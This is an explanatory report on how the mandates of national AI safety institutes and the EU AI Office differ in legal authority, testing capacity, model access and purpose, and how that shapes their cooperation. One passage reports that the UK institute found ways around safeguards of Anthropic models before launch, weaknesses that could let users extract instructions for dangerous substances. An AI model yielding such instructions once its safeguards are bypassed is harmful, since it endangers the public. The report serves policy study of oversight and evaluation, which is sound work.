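# How the differing mandates of national AI safety institutes affect their cooperation

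## The institutes, their network and the terms used to compare them

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for a government. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed within a year. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, now belong to a network of these bodies, which has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Its members exchange methods, have run a few joint tests and publish shared guidance on testing. One member enforces a law that binds AI developers, others can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and some had no dedicated institute when they joined. It is much less clear which of these differences stop the members from working together, and whether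 dividing the work among them would help.

### What an institute does

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a survey by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes three jobs that governments gave the new institutes: doing technical research, testing models with the companies that build them, and giving guidance to the public and private sectors. A single government body rarely does all three. Allen and Adamson attribute the combination to the speed of AI development and the number of open research questions, which mean that a government needs its own experts for each job.

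The testing consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the refusals and filters a developer uses to try to keep users from getting, for example, instructions for a weapon. The evaluator first decides which question the test should answer and picks relevant tasks, often from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. The evaluator then sets the conditions, such as how long the model may work and what counts as a correct answer. The evaluator also has to draw out the model's best performance, a step called capability elicitation, because a model that fails a task under one set of instructions may solve it under another. Throughout, the evaluator keeps logs and checks them for faults in the test itself. This sequence broadly follows *International evaluation best practice and open questions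 in AI measurement* (2026), a post in which Britain's AI Security Institute summarises the Network's first guidance document.

Differences in elicitation can complicate cooperation, because two institutes can test the same model in good faith and reach different views of its risk. A tester with little skill or computing time will tend to get low scores, and a low score on a dangerous task makes the model seem safer. The institutes cannot always resolve the disagreement by publishing everything. The Canadian institute, whose position the AI Security Institute also summarises, wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing these could help people misuse a model, and the test questions could leak into the training data of later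 models.

Governments care most about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and would like to examine them before the public can use them. Permission to test a model before its release is called pre-deployment access. The dangers CSIS describes range from deepfakes to the use of AI for bioterrorism. If a test finds such a danger before release, the developer has time to repair the safeguards or hold the model back. After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still change it or switch it off, but people will already have used it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run and test it, copies stay in circulation permanently. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the American testing body cooperates with Anthropic, Google DeepMind,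 OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and that its scientists examine unreleased models for risks and vulnerabilities.

There is also a commercial argument for testing. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, told CSIS that safety promotes trust and that trust promotes adoption. Allen and Adamson hope that the institutes might one day do for AI what the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does for cars. It crash-tests new models and awards them up to five stars, and most manufacturers take part willingly because a good rating sells cars. The comparison is imperfect because an outside tester can simply buy a new car but normally needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model, which exists only on the developer's computers.

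### How the Network came about

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), agreeing to work towards a network of institutes. The statement lists steps that the signatories "may" take, including sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and jointly creating evaluations. It does not specify who would lead a network or how its members would vote. CSIS took the default to be a group without a hierarchy that acts by consensus or with whichever members opt in.

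Although Kenya had not signed in Seoul, the US secretaries of commerce and state, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, announced it that September as the last of the network's initial members. Germany and Italy did sign but have no seat of their own.

The United States chaired the members' first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), a fact sheet from the standards agency that housed the American institute, AI companies, academics and scientists from non-member governments also took part. The agenda covered synthetic content such as deepfakes, risk assessment and the testing of foundation models (large models on which others build applications). Experts from three of the institutes had already led a first joint test. NIST also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic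 content. The money came from separate pledges by three members (the United States, Australia and Korea), two philanthropies and a fund that AI developers support, not from a common budget.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four priority areas in its mission statement of 21 November: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. For research, the members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced systems and share relevant results. For testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, possibly including joint exercises and the exchange of domestic test results. Guidance covers shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results. For inclusion, they plan to share information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development. Each of these plans is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate",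 and the members commit to the whole list only "in line with our mandates".

The members call the Network "a forum", and joining it gives an institute no new powers. An institute that cannot compel a company to hand over a model at home cannot do so as a member either. If an institute has promised a developer confidentiality, it must still keep that promise when a partner asks for the results. The members' joint work therefore depends on the powers, people and models that each of them already has.

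In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the change of name from International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of 9 December, presents the change as a response to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. It also announces the United Kingdom as Network Coordinator. It describes the role loosely, as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI around the world, and mentions no authority over other members.

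The new name leaves out the word "safety". In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post, the Network describes its work as "re-focused" on the science behind evaluation. This aim is narrower than the 2024 mission, which referred to peace, prosperity and access to the benefits of AI for all countries. It may also be easier to agree on, since members can share a method of measurement without settling what "AI safety" covers. CSIS noted in 2024 that organisations disagree over whether the term includes ethics, bias and less capable systems. By the time the members met again in Seoul in 2026, they had completed their first guidance document, the *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), on the automated evaluation of language models.

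### The ten members

The word "institute" covers rather different kinds of bodies. Even the founding mission statement refers to both safety institutes and "government mandated offices".

| Member | Body | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Ministry that takes part in the Network's work |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Government institute |
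| European Union | AI Office | Part of the European Commission; enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | National evaluation institute |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Unit of a government agency for information technology |
| Kenya | Government office | No decision on a dedicated institute by October 2024 |
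| Korea | AI Safety Institute | Unit of a government-funded research organisation |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Part of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (the UK institute), until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute | Unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the US center) | Unit of the Department of Commerce |

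The American name is the least settled entry. It appears in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an October 2026 news report that also describes a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to the White House. The host organisations listed for Japan, Korea and Singapore are those CSIS recorded in October 2024.

A body's place in government probably shapes what it can offer its partners. CSIS suggests that different hosts may give members different strengths, but does not pursue the idea. A unit inside a ministry works close to officials who answer to a minister, while an institute at a university can draw on the researchers around it. Some members also rely on outside organisations for technical skill. For one of the Network's joint tests, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits the Australian technical work to four other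 organisations, including Data61, part of the national science agency, and an institute at the University of New South Wales. France's position is unusual because it is a member of the Network, while companies on its territory fall under the law that the AI Office enforces.

### Mandate and its four parts

In 2024, CSIS compared the members against a list of nine possible functions, ranging from research and testing to forming consortia, and found that most members intended to carry out the first seven. The other two were investigating breaches of domestic law, which only the European Union had taken on, and encouraging domestic innovation. Allen and Adamson saw this overlap as "a strong basis for collaboration". They relied on public statements by the institutes and officials, at a time when most of the institutes were only months old. A list of functions can show that two institutes both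 intend to test models, but not whether companies have to let them or whether they employ anyone who could do it well.

To explain why joint work succeeds or fails, a comparison needs a fuller definition of mandate that covers both what a government has told its institute to do and what it has equipped it to do. The definition has four parts.

Legal authority is the power to require a company to do something. The EU AI Act gives the AI Office this power. A voluntary evaluator is an institute that tests models only with the developer's consent or after public release.

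Capacity means the money, staff, computing power and technical skill that an institute can use. It affects how many tests an institute can run and also what those tests find, because the results depend partly on how well the institute can elicit a model's capabilities.

Access refers to which models an institute may test, how early, and with which safeguards on or off. Tests with the safeguards on show how well the product resists misuse, while tests with them off show what the underlying model could do for someone who got past them.

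Purpose, the fourth part, covers which risks a government tells its institute to address and which national interests to serve. These purposes can conflict even within the Network. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce instructed the US center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and one of the center's partners in the Network is a foreign regulator.

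An institute may have the legal right to demand any model but no staff able to test one. Britain had the reverse problem in 2026, when its institute had testers but could not get access to a new model. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Washington asked Anthropic, OpenAI and other major companies to withhold their models from the UK institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its new Claude Mythos 5.1. The request did not change the institute's budget, staff or instructions. It came from the host country, the one whose law governs the developer, which for most frontier models is the United States. The United States reversed the request after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The account of the reversal comes from the Telegraph, which reported it on 11 October. Trump's spokespeople, Anthropic and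 OpenAI had not yet commented when The Business Times published the Reuters story *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

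## What the law lets each institute do

British officials, who lost access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, had never had a legal right to it. The UK institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and only legislation could change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Most of the other members are in much the same position, although their legal forms differ. Singapore's institute belongs to a university, while Korea's has its own article in a national law. A firmer legal basis does not necessarily give an institute more power over developers.

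### Four levels of authority

Legal authority is a matter of degree, and one way to rank it is by what a company risks if it refuses an institute's request. Suppose an institute wants to examine a model a month before its release.

- Advise: the institute publishes guidance on how to test such a model, and the company can ignore it.
- Request: the institute asks for the model, and the company can refuse without breaking any law.
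- Require: the institute demands the model or information about it, and refusal is unlawful.
- Punish: the institute can make refusal costly, for example with a fine or an order to suspend the product.

A company may treat a legal requirement much like a request if the legislature attaches no penalty to it, or only a small one.

The scale describes one body at a time. A government may give strong powers to a minister or regulator and none to its institute. A foreign partner who looks only at the institute will then underestimate what the government could do with a test result.

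The scale also leaves out influence, which can be considerable. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) argue in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that being part of a government has probably helped institutes negotiate for models, since a company that refuses to cooperate may face stricter rules later. The White House relied on influence when it asked that American agencies finish their reviews before British testers saw new models. Its request had no more legal force than one from the UK institute, but US-based companies have more to lose by displeasing the US government than the British one, and British testers did not regain access for 17 days.

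### Nine members without compulsory powers

None of the Network's nine national members appears able to demand a model through its institute, but the European Union's AI Office, which is also in the Network, can.

| Member | Host body | Legal basis of the institute | Strongest power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision announced in November 2025 | Request |
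| Canada | Federal government | Commitment in the 2024 federal budget | Request |
| France | Existing public agencies | Government decision | Request |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision of February 2024 | Request |
| Kenya | Government office | No decision on a dedicated institute by October 2024 | Request |
| Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Request; the science minister can issue orders |
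| Singapore | Research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of May 2024 | Request |
| United Kingdom | Government ministry | Government decision of November 2023 | Request, under voluntary agreements |
| United States | NIST, the standards agency of the Department of Commerce | Government decision of November 2023 | Request, under voluntary agreements |

Any public body can ask a company for something, so the last column is an upper limit and a poor guide to how often companies agree. The legal basis matters more for how secure an institute's position is and who can change its instructions.

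The UK institute is a directorate of a ministry. It began as a task force that the government announced in April 2023 and then renamed. Ministers turned it into an institute that November without an Act of Parliament, and they could merge or close it the same way. They may already have moved it. In 2024 its parent was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, lists the institute beside a department for digital and culture. What the institute can test depends on voluntary agreements with the major developers, which The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes as the source of its access before deployment.

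The US center is one step further from ministers because it is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST is known for measurement and technical standards, and companies mostly follow its AI guidance by choice. The department still renamed the center and gave it new instructions in 2025 by announcement. If three of its senior officials start reporting to the White House, as CNA described in October 2026, the center could gain a good deal of influence with developers without gaining legal authority.

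Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Araujo and colleagues quote the institute's description of its role, which covers conducting surveys on AI safety, studying evaluation methods and creating standards. This work is mostly advisory, and Japan's 2025 AI promotion law gave the institute no way to compel developers. The law calls on businesses to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalties for those that do not.

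Singapore designated an existing university research centre, founded in 2022, as its institute. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, names the Info-communications Media Development Authority as the institute's parent body. A university centre cannot give orders to a company, so any legal pressure would have to come from that authority or from a ministry. The Canadian institute began as a commitment in the federal budget for 2024 to 2029. A budget commitment can pay for testers but places no duty on the companies whose models they want to test.

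The French arrangement is harder to classify. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations listed an AI Evaluation Center under Inria, the national research institute for computer science, and the LNE, the national laboratory for metrology and testing. INESIA, which now holds the French seat, seems to coordinate existing agencies of this kind without a legal personality of its own. If so, it can have no powers beyond those the agencies already hold, and a partner that wants a binding commitment would need to get it from an agency or a ministry.

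The Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, to be set up within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and to start work in early 2026. Kenya takes part in the Network through a government office. Neither gives the Network another member with the legal power to require developers to provide a model.

### The "first wave" and the bodies that came later

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They thought it was hard to reconcile this model with a complex bureaucracy or with responsibility for everything a government does about AI.

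The early institutes regarded their lack of regulatory powers partly as an advantage. A body that issues licences or fines has to follow procedures to show that it treats companies fairly, which slows it down, and its decisions attract political attention. Without these powers, the institutes could stay small and concentrate on testing a technology that was changing quickly. But they also depended on the companies for access, and Araujo and colleagues noted concerns that close relations with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

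The group never included every member of the Network. Araujo and colleagues set the AI Office apart because of its regulatory role, called the Singaporean and Canadian bodies "potentially similar" and thought that France, with its emphasis on innovation, might start a second wave. Australia did not announce its institute until a year later. Like the British institute, it is a unit within a ministry. Singapore's institute is based in a university, so the term "government institution" fits it only loosely. The Korean institute, which opened in November 2024, meets most of the criteria, including the lack of regulatory powers, but it has since gained a statutory basis, which none of the original three had.

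Araujo and colleagues wrote that governments had not granted hard regulatory powers "so far", suggesting that this might soon change. Two years later, it had barely changed for the national institutes. The shared commitment to safety has been less durable, at least in name, because the British and American bodies have both dropped "safety" from their titles.

### Korea: a legal basis without the power to compel

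Korea shows most clearly that founding an institute in law does not by itself give it legal authority. Its Framework Act on artificial intelligence, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its introduction that the law establishes an AI safety research institute. Smart City Korea's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), a Korean government summary, presents Article 12 as the basis for operating a specialised body to protect people's lives and property from AI risks, as does an OECD summary.

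The Korean institute opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported the plan to set it up within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, with divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. Officials had visited the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan to study how the institutes there worked.

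According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act has the Minister of Science and ICT establish, designate or operate an institute that researches and analyses safety risks. Because the Act provides for this function, it is harder to abolish than that of an institute that exists only by ministerial decision. The current organisation has less protection, because "designate" seems to let the minister give the job to another body. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation* summarises a draft decree on how the government designates and runs the institute and the bodies responsible for AI policy and for industrial clusters.

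In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version of the amended Act (2026), Article 12 is in a chapter on national planning and advisory bodies. The compulsory provisions come later, with the duty to ensure AI safety in Article 32, investigations in Article 40 and administrative fines in Article 43. The minister has the power to issue suspension and corrective orders, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The institute can study a model and publish its findings, but developers do not have to cooperate with it.

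The institute's statutory role is modest, as one reform proposal illustrates. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, recommends amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems after deployment. The institute would test models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF wants to base oversight on how systems perform in use, and would drop the computing power used in training as a criterion because it predicts risk poorly. Even with this change, the institute would have no right of access to unreleased models, which interest the other members' testers most.

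The statute gives foreign partners some assurance that a Korean institute will still exist in a few years, but it does not help them obtain a model that its developer wants to withhold. The Korean institute therefore has the same level of authority as its British counterpart, which has no statute.

### Findings that another authority can act on

The Korean Act also shows how an institute without powers can matter to a regulator. According to an analysis from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, a company with a large AI system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, maintain a system for responding to safety accidents, and submit the results to the minister. If the minister finds the company in breach, the company faces an order to correct the problem or suspend the activity, and a fine if it ignores the order.

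The institute's testers could contribute to this process by checking whether a company's account of the risks matches how the model behaves, or by telling the minister about a problem the company missed. Their findings could then lead to a binding order, though the institute cannot issue one itself.

In practice the pressure is rather weak. IAPP puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. An order to suspend a product could cost a company far more in lost business, but the penalty for disobeying it is the same fine. The ministry has also granted a grace period of at least one year from the start of the law, Digital Today reports, and has asked more than 40 experts to help work out improvements. The Act does make foreign developers easier to reach, since those covered must name a representative in Korea and can be fined if they don't.

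Britain has no equivalent way to act on a finding about a frontier model. In the House of Lords in June 2026, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that the UK institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of the weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. A developer may fix a flaw between the test and the release, so a launch after a bad result does not prove that the company ignored it. But the decision to release was Anthropic's alone, because no British authority had the power to delay it.

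The difference could affect what partners are willing to share. If a British tester passed a confidential result to Korean colleagues, it might reach a minister who can give orders to the developer. Developers may well ask about this before they let one institute share its results with another. A similar question arises in France, since the AI Office could use INESIA's findings about a company. The Korean and French institutes are themselves as powerless as most of the others, so a developer would worry about the minister or the AI Office instead.

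### Proposals to give the UK institute statutory powers

British politicians have been discussing compulsory powers since before the Network existed. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies making the most advanced models. It said binding rules might damage the good relations that the UK institute's testing depended on, or might support the institute's work by stopping companies from backing out of voluntary commitments.

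In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. She replied, in the text published as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that existing expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This approach suits an AI product in a hospital or a bank, where a regulator already supervises the user. It is less helpful with a general model before release, when there are no users to supervise. By autumn 2026, the promised AI bill had still made no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

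Supporters of legislation disagree over who should hold the powers. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* proposes putting the institute itself on a statutory footing and making it a regulator of the most advanced systems. The peer who raised the Anthropic release similarly asked for the institute to have the power to delay or prevent dangerous launches.

The House of Commons committee that covers business and science wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. The institute would supply technical evidence, while ministers would decide how much risk society should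 accept. The committee lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

Separation would let the institute keep the small, technical character that Araujo and colleagues valued, and nobody would have to judge a company on evidence they had gathered. It would also leave the institute more like its partners in the Network. But it probably would not reassure developers as much as its supporters might hope. A company that hands over a model will want to know whether a bad result could stop a launch, and under the committee's plan it could, whichever office signed the order.

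The government has moved towards narrower measures. In September 2026 it declined to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, but it was still considering action against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

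On 19 October the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and accounts of its reach differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would go much further, letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Such powers would put the government at the top of the scale of authority, but they would belong to the government, and the institute would at most help to use them.

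Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation already delays their arrival. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, against 11% in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against the amendment because Britain had no general AI statute, so such powers cannot have caused its delays. Her point about dependence is harder to answer, because the ultimate sanction against a foreign developer, keeping its product out of the British market, would also deprive British companies of it.

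Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest an approach that relies less on compulsion. The institute could help set the requirements for evaluating AI in critical national infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. The government would then have leverage as a customer. They acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its current remit as a security research body and would need a political decision. A developer that did not sell to such customers could still refuse to hand over a model.

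In mid-November the institute still had no legal power to compel access. At the end of the month, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He proposed international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks, but his message to the companies was again a request.

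The cyber bill could also limit cooperation. Telecompaper reports that it would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That includes five of Britain's nine partners in the Network, but not Japan, Kenya, Korea or Singapore. If the restriction applied to what the government learned about AI models under its new powers, Britain, as the Network's coordinator, would have more information than before but could share it with only those five.

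## The EU AI Office: a regulator among voluntary evaluators

The European Union already has most of the powers that British ministers were considering in autumn 2026. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its model, require it to change the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine it. The Commission's AI Office does this work and also represents the EU in the Network. Its staff therefore discuss testing methods with institutes that depend on developers' goodwill, while helping to prepare decisions that could cost the same developers hundreds of millions of euros.

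### From a request for documents to a fine

The powers cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Developers of these models generally have to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them (including by attacking their safeguards), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers based outside the EU have the same duties if they offer a model in the EU, under Article 2 as amended and reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

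Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance with the Act, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power to request information as the foundation for the AI Office's other powers, because without reliable information about a model's abilities and training, the Office cannot tell whether the developer is meeting its obligations.

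Testing the model takes more preparation. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it gathered was insufficient to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. "In particular" suggests that other evidence would also do, perhaps including a finding by another institute. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but does not need its consent. The Commission can then request access to the model, giving its reasons and a deadline, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

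The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send questions to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, has a much longer list, which includes the model weights (the trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also tell the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot see the testers' questions. A voluntary evaluator can ask for all of this too, but the developer decides how much to grant.

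If the Commission finds a problem, it can use Article 93 to require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The other measures need only be necessary and appropriate, although a court would presumably want strong evidence before it accepted a recall. The AI Office may again hold a dialogue first. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores a request risks a fine. A recall would achieve much less with an open-weight model, since the developer cannot call back the copies.

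Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, compared with roughly $20,000 under the Korean Act. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a required measure, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and, under the July rules, allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

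The July rules let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and have prima facie evidence of an infringement (evidence that seems sufficient at first sight). Even with an alarming test result, the Commission would have to point to a duty that the developer had probably breached, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks.

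The Act is less clear about how early the Commission can demand access. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer could therefore argue that an unreleased model is outside the AI Office's authority, although the power to stop a release implies that the Commission expects to act before release in at least some cases. If the developer's argument held, the AI Office would often see a model later than the UK institute or the US center do under their voluntary agreements.

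### The start of enforcement and the 2026 amendments

Developers' duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to request information, evaluate models, require measures and impose fines. The July procedural rules governing these powers came into force eight days later, on 10 August. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

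Shortly before the powers began, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It came into force on 27 July and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It included no similar postponement for developers of general-purpose models, and it left Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 and the Act's confidentiality rule unchanged.

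The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, and for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. A chatbot from the company that trained the model would usually come under the AI Office, while a bank's chatbot built on the same model would remain with a national authority. Exceptions to the office's responsibility for systems built on a company's own model include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products with their own EU safety laws.

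For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. It can also make a company's commitments binding and impose penalties for each day the company fails to comply, up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the date these powers also became applicable. The right to enter premises applies only within the EU, so it does not cover a developer's American headquarters.

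The wider remit also affects which results from other institutes could interest the AI Office. Before the Omnibus, a weakness in a product's safeguards would often have been a matter for national authorities. Now the AI Office may be responsible for the product as well as the model, at least when the same company makes both.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it issued binding requests for information. This was a modest start, because such requests mainly produce what a developer has written about its own model and do not imply that the Commission has found a breach. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, but it must first consult the Board, arrange access and perhaps find experts. A contested case could easily take more than a year, but the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement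 ends, or up to ten if its investigation repeatedly restarts the limitation period.

Critics have called the AI Office slow and understaffed since its first months. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations noted that more than 104 days after its launch, the office had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, as its head of AI safety within 74 days. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* questioned whether the unit, one of five in the office, would have the staff and money to test models as other institutes did, and expected rigid decision-making to slow it down.

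EU legislators seem to have taken the complaint seriously. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" for enforcement, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Both provisions are subject to the normal budget process, so neither guarantees a particular sum. The office can also reclaim its costs from a company that breaks the rules on AI systems, but only after it has done the work. More staff might not have solved some problems, such as the EU's struggle to get access to Anthropic's Mythos.

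Oxford Law Blogs (2025) raised a different worry, that companies would use trade secrets to delay the authorities. On this account, a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality, the authority must litigate its right to the material before seeing it, and the Act has no built-in way to settle such disputes. The July 2026 rules address part of the problem by letting the Commission set a deadline for a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document, and treat the information as non-confidential if the company fails to do so. But these provisions mainly affect what the Commission may disclose to others. If a company refuses to give the Commission the material, the main sanction is still a fine, which the company may prefer to fight in court.

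### What the AI Office may pass on to partners

Article 78 limits what the AI Office can do with a developer's documents. It requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including business secrets and source code. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's preamble, links this duty to "trustful and constructive cooperation" among EU and national authorities but does not mention foreign partners.

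The article's fifth paragraph, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". They must have a confidentiality arrangement with those authorities that guarantees adequate protection, and the exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements.

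Most members of the Network are not regulatory authorities, because the national institutes outside the EU cannot regulate developers. Even a strict confidentiality arrangement would not change that. The Act does not define "regulatory authority", so there is some room for argument. The Korean science ministry, for example, has a better claim to be one than the Korean institute, because the minister can order a company to suspend an activity. The ministry might therefore be able to receive a document that it could not share with its own testers.

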